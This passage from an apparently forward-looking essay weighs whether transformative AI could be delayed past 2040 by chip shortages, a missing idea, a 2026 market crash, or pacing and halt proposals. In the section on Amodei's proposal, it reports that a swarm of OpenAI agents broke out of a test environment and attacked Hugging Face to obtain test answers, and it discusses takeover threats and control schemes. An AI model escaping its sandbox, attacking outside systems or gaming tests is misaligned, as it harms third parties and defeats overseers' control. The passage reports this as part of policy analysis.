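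One explanation is that developers got a temporary boost by moving compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. An online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, also finds roughly tenfold annual growth and forecasts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute. The other explanation is that AI has started to do enough of the research to make progress faster with the same number of chips.

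Measurements of time horizons are uncertain, especially for long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Projections from week-long to month-long tasks assume no similar change in difficulty.

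### Can AI research outrun its chips?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The length of the delay depends mostly on whether the assumption is right.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has been responsible for most of the recent growth in what models can do (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He reported that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than five times GPT-4's total, whereas the growth path that Epoch AI projected in 2024 implied a training run about 40 times as large as GPT-4's by 2026.

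Those figures rule out the simplest version of the shortage argument, in which better AI needs ever-larger training runs that eventually become too large to power. They fit the model of Whitfill and colleagues better than one might expect, because in that model too, algorithms improve through experiments that need chips. Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that quadruples its compute spending each year while keeping its training runs modest presumably needs the rest of the compute for experiments and customers.

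METR's assessment of Anthropic is a more direct challenge. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why the company's progress doubled in speed, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra reasons that AI must be speeding up the researchers much more than twofold, because their work is only one input to progress. She guesses the speedup is about tenfold. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In every economic model he tried, he found a speedup of more than twofold from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

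In an appendix to the slowdown paper, algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and labor, and 1 percent more compute raises the time horizon about twice as much as 1 percent more labor. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. On these assumptions, if the growth rate of compute halved, research labor, counting people and AI together, would have to grow about 5.4-fold a year to keep the time horizon doubling every seven months. If compute stopped growing, labor would have to grow almost 19-fold a year.

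On these figures, a tenfold speedup from AI would offset a halving of compute growth for a little under two years. After that, the speedup would have to be several times larger. This is conceivable, since better AI does more research and can run in many copies, but those copies also need chips. And if experiments limit research more strictly than the appendix assumes, extra labor would soon stop helping, because researchers would have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

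Given this arithmetic, someone could accept METR's findings and still, like Erdil, give low odds to a long feedback loop on fixed compute. AI-driven research has clearly weakened the link between compute and progress. No one knows yet whether it can sustain rapid progress for years after chips become scarce, because chips have been getting more plentiful the whole time.

### The missing idea

Some researchers think current methods lack something essential that more chips would not supply. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that a system trained to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed machines that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in a 2025 interview that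 language models imitate people when they should be learning from the consequences of their own actions.

Patel's own version of the argument is more practical. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), he observed that a human employee becomes valuable over months by learning an employer's preferences and correcting small mistakes, while a language model starts each session almost from scratch. Later that year, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told him that models generalize much worse than people and that the industry had to shift from scaling back to research. Sutskever thought a machine that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

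Some of the latest tests fit this view. METR's November update included tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

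The usual reply is that people have announced many such barriers and developers have passed them with existing methods. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Newsroom America credits this training with the gains in coding and mathematics, which weakens the complaint that these systems merely imitate people. A missing ability may also come gradually. Longer memory and more varied practice could produce something close enough to learning on the job without a great insight. If AI speeds up research, it should also speed up the search for whatever is missing.

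That last point is weaker than the others. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as with code and proofs. It takes years to find out whether a new direction for a whole field was the right choice, so AI has the least practice at making such choices. An AI could make the existing approach twice as efficient every few months and still not find a different one.

Nobody can predict the date of an insight by extrapolating a trend, but hypothetical odds give a sense of scale. If researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding a missing idea each year, the chance that it is still missing after 14 years is about 23 percent, or about 5 percent if AI doubles the pace of the search. On these odds, a delay past 2040 is unlikely but possible. It becomes more likely if several ideas are missing and researchers need one before they can recognize the next.

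### A world short of chips, and a world short of ideas

If chips or electricity ran short, AI would stay expensive, and the most capable systems would go to whoever could pay most, such as banks, armed forces and drug companies. A public health agency might know that an AI could search for vaccine candidates but be unable to afford the computing time. Countries with chip factories and spare electricity would gain influence. Voters would blame data centers for their power bills, and would have more reason to than they do now.

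In such a world, people would also be building power stations, transmission lines and chip factories as fast as they could. The power stations and lines would last for decades, so years of building them for data centers could leave the rest of the economy with a larger grid. Funders who cared about clean energy would find companies eager to buy it, though also tempted by gas, which they could often get sooner. Outsiders could follow progress toward transformative AI fairly easily, because companies can't build chip factories in secret for long.

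If progress stalled for lack of a new idea, conditions would be almost the opposite. Manufacturers would keep supplying chips until investors gave up on further progress, and AI at roughly its current level would become very cheap. The public health agency could run its vaccine search all year. Many jobs would change, as they would on the plateau that Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies, but the warning before transformative AI might be short. The hardware to use the missing idea on a large scale would already exist when somebody found it, so a small group could go from a promising experiment to a powerful system within months.

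### How long a shortage could last

The doubling time gives a rough way to compare shortages. The next table starts from a time horizon of one working week at 50 percent reliability in November 2026, and from METR's measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent reliability in May. The last column uses a time horizon of ten working years as a stand-in for transformative AI, which is a guess.

| Time horizon doubles every | One month at 50% | One month at 80% | Ten years at 80% |
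|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (current pace) | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 7 months (2019–2025 pace) | 2028 | 2029 | 2033 |
| 14 months | 2029 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 28 months | 2031 | 2039 | 2055 |

The last milestone would fall after 2040 only if progress slowed to about a quarter of its current pace almost immediately and never recovered. A slowdown that began in 2028 would have to be more severe, because the time horizon would already be much longer by then. If transformative AI needs a time horizon of less than ten years, it would arrive before 2040 even if the horizon doubled only every 14 months.

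Power plants take three to five years to build and chip factories four to five, so investors would have a reason to end a shortage of either, and enough time to do it. Longer lead times would turn one such wait into several, which could plausibly add about five years, as in Edelman and Ho's estimate for the trillion-dollar cluster. A 15-year delay would require a shortage of something money cannot readily buy. The best candidate here is a missing idea, which would be more likely to delay AI that long if investors lost patience before anyone found it.

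## The view that a financial crash will bring another AI winter

Funders have lost patience with AI twice before, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Each of these AI winters lasted about six years. In the autumn of 2026, shares in AI companies fell so fast that a third winter began to look possible. A crash could slow AI, but it could delay transformative AI past 2040 only if it did lasting damage to research as well as budgets.

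### The first two winters

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The programs of the time could prove simple theorems and solve small puzzles, but they usually failed on larger problems because the number of combinations they had to search grew explosively. The mathematician James Lighthill stressed this weakness in a 1973 review for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government then stopped supporting AI research except at a few universities.

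In 1969, the US Congress required military-funded research to have a definite military purpose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and the main funder of AI research, turned to projects that could be put to use sooner. In 1976 it declined to extend a speech recognition program, even though Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system had met the target of understanding about a thousand words.

Funding returned around 1980. By then, researchers at Stanford had built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by applying hundreds of rules taken from specialists. Such programs, known as expert systems, became the basis of the next boom. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each customer's computer needed, and saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan started a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and converse, and the US and Britain responded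 with large research programs of their own.

The second boom ended in 1987. Many companies ran their expert systems on expensive specialized computers called Lisp machines, and the market for these collapsed once ordinary workstations could do the same job. Expert systems were also costly to maintain, because someone had to update the rules by hand, and they failed on cases the rules did not cover. New managers at DARPA thought expert systems were merely clever programming and cut the budget. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

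Historians usually date this winter from 1987 to 1993, but it lasted much longer for some methods. Researchers popularized backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in 1986. LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s banks were processing checks with their system. Most of the field still ignored neural networks until 2012, when one won an image recognition contest by a wide margin.

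Both earlier AI winters happened because funders withdrew when AI had not done what researchers promised, not because the stock market crashed. In late 2026 AI can do a great deal, but investors doubt whether it will earn back what it costs. That is a less fundamental complaint, but the money now comes mostly from shareholders and lenders, who can withdraw it faster than a government agency can. Chips kept improving through both winters because people wanted them for other purposes. AI is now the main reason to buy the most advanced chips, so a third winter would slow hardware progress too.

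### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Share prices fell in two waves. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a US index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). It recovered a little, then lost about a tenth of its value in the week ending November 20.

News reports differ on how bad that week was, mostly because they describe different indexes. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) calls it the worst since April 2025, while IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) calls it the worst since March 2020. Both are right, because Xinhua is describing the Nasdaq Composite, which had a slightly worse week in April 2025, and IANS is describing the Nasdaq-100, which covers only the largest companies. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More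 Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) also describes the Nasdaq-100, but the closing prices it gives make the loss nearer 14 percent.

The table follows the Nasdaq Composite only. Its October record was about 27,600, judging from the percentage that Stanciuc gives.

| Close in 2026 | Nasdaq Composite | Below October record |
|---|---|---|
| November 5 | 24,315 | 12% |
| November 20 | 22,618 | 18% |
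| December 4 | 24,187 | 12% |

By early December, the index had regained about a third of its loss. After the dot-com boom, the same index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002.

Some of the selling had little to do with AI's prospects. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was around 5 percent, which makes shares less attractive. Shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell more than 40 percent between October 6 and November 20, but during those weeks its chief executive resigned over a personal scandal (the board later reinstated him) and regulators were reportedly examining its accounts. The news of December 4 was more directly about demand. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier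 and nearly 20 percent below the company's target.

### Borrowing to build

Share prices matter more than they used to because the largest technology companies can no longer pay for AI out of their own earnings. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than 210 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year before. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for buildings and equipment, fell 70 percent in a year, to 62 billion dollars over the latest twelve months.

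Three of the four companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The shortfall was 33.5 billion dollars at Amazon, 9.1 billion at Alphabet and 2.1 billion at Meta, while Microsoft had a surplus of 18.6 billion (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). One quarter is weak evidence, and Alphabet's figure includes a European fine of 5.2 billion dollars. Meta also has more than 82 billion dollars in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But the rating agency S&P Global expects a group of six such companies to run deficits in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

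CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, is an example of a weaker borrower. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent in October, according to Minevich's *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026), which also cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63 percent for the chance that the company will default within five years.

The bond yield implies about the same odds. Lenders were demanding a yield 11 percentage points higher than on US government bonds. If they expect to recover 40 percent of their money after a default, an extra 11 points a year covers an 18 percent annual chance of losing the other 60 percent. Over five years, that compounds to about a 63 percent chance of default. The true odds are probably lower, because lenders also want extra return for bearing the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive says its signed contracts more than cover its debts.

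Central banks worry about debts that are harder to see. A hyperscaler often signs a long lease on a data center, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the lease does not appear among the hyperscaler's debts until the building is in use. According to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) counted more than 4 trillion dollars of such commitments at eight companies. The US Federal Reserve counted more than 3 trillion at seven. The totals differ because the banks chose different companies and used different methods.

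Some of the demand for AI also comes from the companies that supply it. A chipmaker invests in an AI developer, the developer uses the money to buy chips, and both companies appear to be growing. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) explain in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that the International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 of these circular deals. The deals involved $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in return for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue. If one large developer failed, its suppliers would lose a customer and an investment at the same time.

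The official view has become gloomier over the year. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks to financial stability moderate. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, still considers euro area banks strong and not materially exposed to a fall in AI shares, but adds that they could be hurt indirectly through their links with the investment funds and insurers that are exposed.

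### From share prices to slower progress

A company keeps its cash when its share price falls, but raising more by selling shares takes a larger stake from existing owners. If a firm worth a trillion dollars sells 100 billion dollars of new shares, the existing owners give up about 9 percent of the company. At half the share price, they give up about 17 percent to raise the same amount.

Borrowing also gets harder and more expensive after a crash, which discourages new buildings and power supplies more than new chips. The bonds that paid for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana yielded 6.58 percent, while CoreWeave's yielded 16 percent. Repaying a billion dollars over six years, roughly the useful life of an AI server, takes about 207 million dollars a year at the lower rate and 271 million at the higher, almost a third more. For a building paid off over 20 years, the higher rate raises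 the annual payment by about 85 percent. Because buildings also take longer to finish than chips, a credit squeeze in 2027 might not leave developers short of computing power until 2029.

Chip orders would fall slowly at first because companies have already signed contracts. Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. Once orders fell, manufacturers would postpone new factories, and chips could stay scarce for years after investment recovered.

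Developers would then have to divide a stock of chips that had stopped growing between serving customers and running experiments. A company short of cash will favor paying customers, and with fewer experiments its researchers will find improvements more slowly.

A crash could still help developers that have cash, since they could afford more experiments if half-empty data centers cut their prices to attract tenants. Anthropic may be in that position because it held the largest public share sale ever on November 19, one day before the worst of the sell-off.

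### The case that AI would recover quickly

Sales of computing power are still growing fast. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google, according to 王. Microsoft had 677 billion dollars in signed contracts still to deliver, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled, to 115.8 billion dollars. People have also predicted the end of the boom many times. Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, quotes the strategist Dan Greenhaus, who observed that the market reached new highs after each earlier warning.

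This argument's weakness is that revenue has to grow enormously to justify the spending. The research firm Gartner estimates that the owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12 percent return. That is about $2 trillion a year over four years, or 40 times OpenAI's current revenue. Circular deals, in which suppliers fund their customers, also make it hard to tell how much of today's growth would continue without that funding.

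The optimists have a better argument about who holds the debt. Slok (2026), an economist at the investment firm Apollo, notes that much of the money for AI projects comes from pension funds and insurers, whose own obligations run for decades. These investors cannot face a run like the ones that brought down banks in 2008, so they are less likely to sell everything at once. Apollo also invests in such projects, which gives Slok an interest in the conclusion, but the point about runs is sound. Long-term funding makes a sudden panic less likely, though it does not make the investments more profitable.

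Even a severe crash does not necessarily stop a technology. A study by ECB researchers, described in Il Sole 24 Ore, examined earlier booms in railways, in electricity and radio, and in the internet. In each case the technology was transformative, but the share prices of the companies that adopted it crashed.

The telecom bust is the most useful comparison. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable because they expected the internet to grow even faster than it did. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and most of the new fiber lay unused. But internet traffic kept growing, and new owners who had paid very little for the cables could offer cheap capacity to the video and cloud companies of the following decade. Croucher (2026) writes in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that demand eventually caught up, but many of the builders did not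 survive.

AI companies would leave behind less lasting infrastructure than telecom companies did. Fiber lasts for decades, but Alphabet says about 65 percent of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent went on data centers, whose parts last between 7 and 40 years. If demand took ten years to return, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but nearly all the chips would be scrap. The telecom precedent suggests a quick revival if demand recovers within three or four years, but gives less reason to expect one after a longer slump.

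### A three-year stall

Suppose that transformative AI would normally arrive at the start of 2034, and that investment collapses at the start of 2028 and returns three years later. The delay has three parts:

delay = S × (1 − f) + R × (1 − g) + L

S is the length of the stall in years, and f is the speed of progress during it, as a fraction of normal speed. R is the number of years the field then needs to rebuild, and g is the speed of progress in those years. L is how much earlier progress people have to repeat because the knowledge was lost, in years at normal speed.

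If research continues at a third of its normal speed during the three-year stall, the delay is 3 × 2/3, or two years. If research stops completely, the delay is three years. Wear on the chips adds little to the delay. If chips last six years and none are replaced, about half would be gone after three years, but computing power has recently been doubling every nine months. At that pace, manufacturers could replace the lost half in nine months.

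The delay becomes much longer if researchers leave the field. Suppose the best ones have gone into finance or other sciences, few students have replaced them, and the field works at half speed for six years after funding returns. That adds three years to the delay. If companies also dissolved before anyone wrote down how their models were trained, repeating the work might take another two.

| What happens during and after the stall | Delay | Arrival |
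|---|---|---|
| Research continues at a third of normal speed | 2 years | 2036 |
| Research stops, then resumes at full speed | 3 years | 2037 |
| Research stops and half the chips wear out | 3.75 years | late 2037 |
| Research stops and researchers disperse | 6 years | 2040 |
| Researchers disperse and knowledge is lost | 8 years | 2042 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for other dates. A stall delays AI by at most about its own length unless some damage remains after the funding returns.

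That kind of damage did occur after 1987. Students avoided neural networks, and the field depended for years on a few stubborn people, including LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. It is less likely now because thousands of people know how to train a large model, the main methods are public, and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. AI also does a growing share of the research, and models would remain available even if researchers left for other careers when their grants ran out. Running the models takes only chips, which would be cheap after a crash.

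Whether a crash would make transformative AI late depends on when it would otherwise have arrived. Kokotajlo forecasts that AI research will be fully automated around the end of 2028. On that timeline, a crash would have to come very soon and delay AI by more than eleven years, nearly twice the usual length given for either earlier winter. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, so even a three-year stall would make AI late in many of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived just before the cutoff.

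### The economy after a crash

The direct loss would be modest, since Furman estimates that the boom has added only about 0.6 percent to US output. The indirect losses could be much larger, because Americans hold so much of their savings in shares. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of 2000 would destroy more than 20 trillion dollars of American household wealth and take about two percentage points off growth, enough to cause a recession in most years.

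Governments would find it harder to respond to a crash than they did in 2001 or 2008. Tax revenue would fall while spending on the unemployed rose, and many governments already have large debts. In early December 2026, with inflation still a concern, investors saw a 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that month. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that policymakers have much less room than in the past to support the economy after a shock. A crash would eventually lower inflation and interest rates, but the first budgets after it would be tight. Research councils, aid agencies and pandemic preparedness offices are easy to cut because the damage takes years to show. Charities that depend on AI shares would also have less to give when they were needed most.

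Computing power, however, would be plentiful for a while. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused data centers between 2028 and 2031. A university that cannot afford a large experiment in 2026 might then rent the machines for a small fraction of the price. AI services could still become more expensive at first if developers that had been selling below cost could no longer find investors to cover their losses. Towns near abandoned projects would have spare electricity, but they might also have to pay for the power lines.

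A crash would change which companies lead the AI industry. Companies with other sources of income, such as Google with its advertising, could keep paying their researchers and buy failed rivals cheaply. OpenAI and the debt-heavy owners of data centers would be most at risk. Developers with government support, in China and elsewhere, would depend less on financial markets and might catch up.

After a third AI winter, few people would listen to those who had forecast transformative AI for the late 2020s. A 2005 *New York Times* article on AI's revival reported that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming like dreamers. Officials might dismiss any new warning as a repeat of the old ones, even if the earlier forecasters had misjudged only the funding. Progress could then resume with few people in government watching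 for it.

### How to tell a correction from a winter

Share prices are a poor guide, since they fell by more than three quarters after 2000 while the internet kept spreading. Croucher suggests watching the companies' spending plans, their free cash flow and the extra interest that lenders charge them.

When the four hyperscalers last reported, in late October, they still expected to spend 720 to 740 billion dollars in 2026 and more in 2027, perhaps a trillion by Fitzgerald's estimate. Those reports came before the worst of the selling, so the next quarterly reports will be a better test of their plans. Raising spending by less than planned would be a correction, but if they cut it below the 2026 level and keep it there for several years, AI developers will face the kind of stall described above.

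The danger sign in the debt market would be trouble borrowing that spreads from weak companies to strong ones. Lenders already charge hyperscalers somewhat more than before, but still far less than they charge CoreWeave. If Alphabet or Microsoft struggled to borrow at a reasonable rate, hardly anyone else in the industry could borrow.

OpenAI's flat revenue could mean that businesses prefer its rivals' models, which would hurt only OpenAI and its lenders. If revenue stopped growing at every large developer, the situation would look more like 1987, when buyers gave up on the product itself.

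An AI winter would be under way if researchers left the field and students stopped applying to replace them. This sign would be the slowest to appear, but the most important for judging whether transformative AI might arrive after 2040. Layoffs at AI companies would not mean much if the researchers found similar work at others within a few months.

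## The view that governments and companies will hold AI back

A crash would slow AI because investors had stopped believing in it. Governments and companies could also slow it deliberately, because they expect it to work and fear what it might do. For years, calls to slow AI came mostly from outside the industry, but in the second half of 2026, employees and chief executives of the leading AI companies began making them too.

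The proposals range from a delay of about a year to a halt lasting decades. Nearly all limit compute, which is easier to count than any other input to AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, whereas a new algorithm can be sent by email. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have that much computing power, so inspectors would have few places to visit.

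### A delay of a year or two

The mildest proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gives two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

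Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would also agree to limit the speed of progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination between rivals are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer.

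Anthropic committed to working with independent evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have access as evaluators, and that Anthropic can redact parts of their reports but cannot veto them.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a more exact rule, under which a company could use at most 15 percent of its compute to make AI more capable (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). The company in the paper's example starts at 64 percent and moves most of the difference to serving customers and to safety research. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Research that helps both safety and capabilities counts toward the 15 percent, so a company can't escape the limit by relabeling capabilities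 work as safety research. One company could adopt the rule on its own, and a government could later make it compulsory.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cutting research from 64 to 15 percent of a company's compute leaves it with a little under a quarter of its research compute. If its total compute grows three- to fourfold a year, its research compute will return to its earlier level in 13 to 16 months and keep growing at the same rate. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

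In August, the same group suggested several stricter rules for the US in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish in full, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Alternatively, companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's ideal is a legal limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. That comes to about 11 percent a year, which shows how hard it would be to agree on a number.

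### Plan A: ten more years before superintelligence

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes a much longer delay, in which the US and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, and gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it will happen. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

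Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the two governments would check on each other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few factories can make them. Then they would trace existing chips, most of which are in data centers too large to hide. The team expects them to find 98.5 percent. All the new and traced chips would go to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors could see what the other was doing. The monitoring technology needs another year or two of development, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center.

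Companies would keep training better models, up to a limit that both countries raise together. They would publish their training methods so that competitors elsewhere could catch up and nobody would gain a commanding lead. In the mid-2030s, everyone would pause once AI was about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centers, would work on making superintelligence safe. If they had not succeeded by 2040, the pause could continue.

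The two governments would not trust each other, so each would need a way to destroy any data center the other had built since the deal. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes two methods. New chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Or the US could put its new data centers in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them with less risk of starting a world war. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

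### A halt that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, wants AI development to stop well before reaching it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to bring this about. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

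The upper limit is a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and MIRI estimates that such a run would cost around a million dollars. Existing laws have much higher thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the threshold in California's law on frontier models is 10^26. Neither law bans models above its threshold. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and if the limit were too high, there might be no chance to correct it.

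The US and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Intelligence agencies would search for existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Countries that refused would face export controls and sanctions, and possibly action to disrupt their projects.

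People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized AI, such as self-driving cars. The halt would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

### Why a limit on training weakens over time

As algorithms and data improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. If efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years a training run of *C* operations does as much as this many operations would have done at the start:

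effective compute = C × a^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, it rises 100-fold in about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6), so what took 10^26 operations when the treaty was signed could then be done within MIRI's limit of 10^24.

That would be enough to match some of the best models of 2026. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that the company had trained most of the models it released that year with less, and many with far less. Without other restrictions, a treaty signed now might hold AI below its present level for less than three years. The next table shows how much longer AI would take to reach that level if efficiency grew more slowly.

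| Growth in efficiency | Years until a fixed limit allows the equivalent of 100 times more compute |
|---|---|
| 6-fold a year (recent estimate) | 2.6 |
| 3-fold a year (older estimate) | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 11 |
| 1.2-fold a year | 25 |

This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more capable general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to track through interviews and whistleblower programs. Developers running a monitored training job would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules.

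Limits on research compute would also help slow AI progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency gains would gradually shrink if compute for experiments stopped growing. But the model leaves out the work AI itself can do, and a single discovery can still cause a large jump in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

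Efficiency gains would also make hidden chips more dangerous. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, they could do equivalent work in about a week.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning and more time to answer. With a small amount of additional compute, o1 scored 77 percent on a set of hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48 percent. A compute limit that counted only the main run would miss such gains.

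Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of AI research. After that point, they warned, governments would need to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this stage has begun, so a halt agreed in 2027 would probably need stricter controls than the 2025 draft contains.

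### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposes limiting AI's capability directly by having companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

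A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits on perplexity, which is calculated from the same pretraining loss that Anthropic has published. Each company would promise not to go past a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This kind of limit does not weaken as algorithms improve, because it applies to the finished model however little compute went into it. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, for much the same reason.

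Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures but thinks this one would make a poor limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. It would also be easy to game and would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 supports his point about what the measure leaves out.

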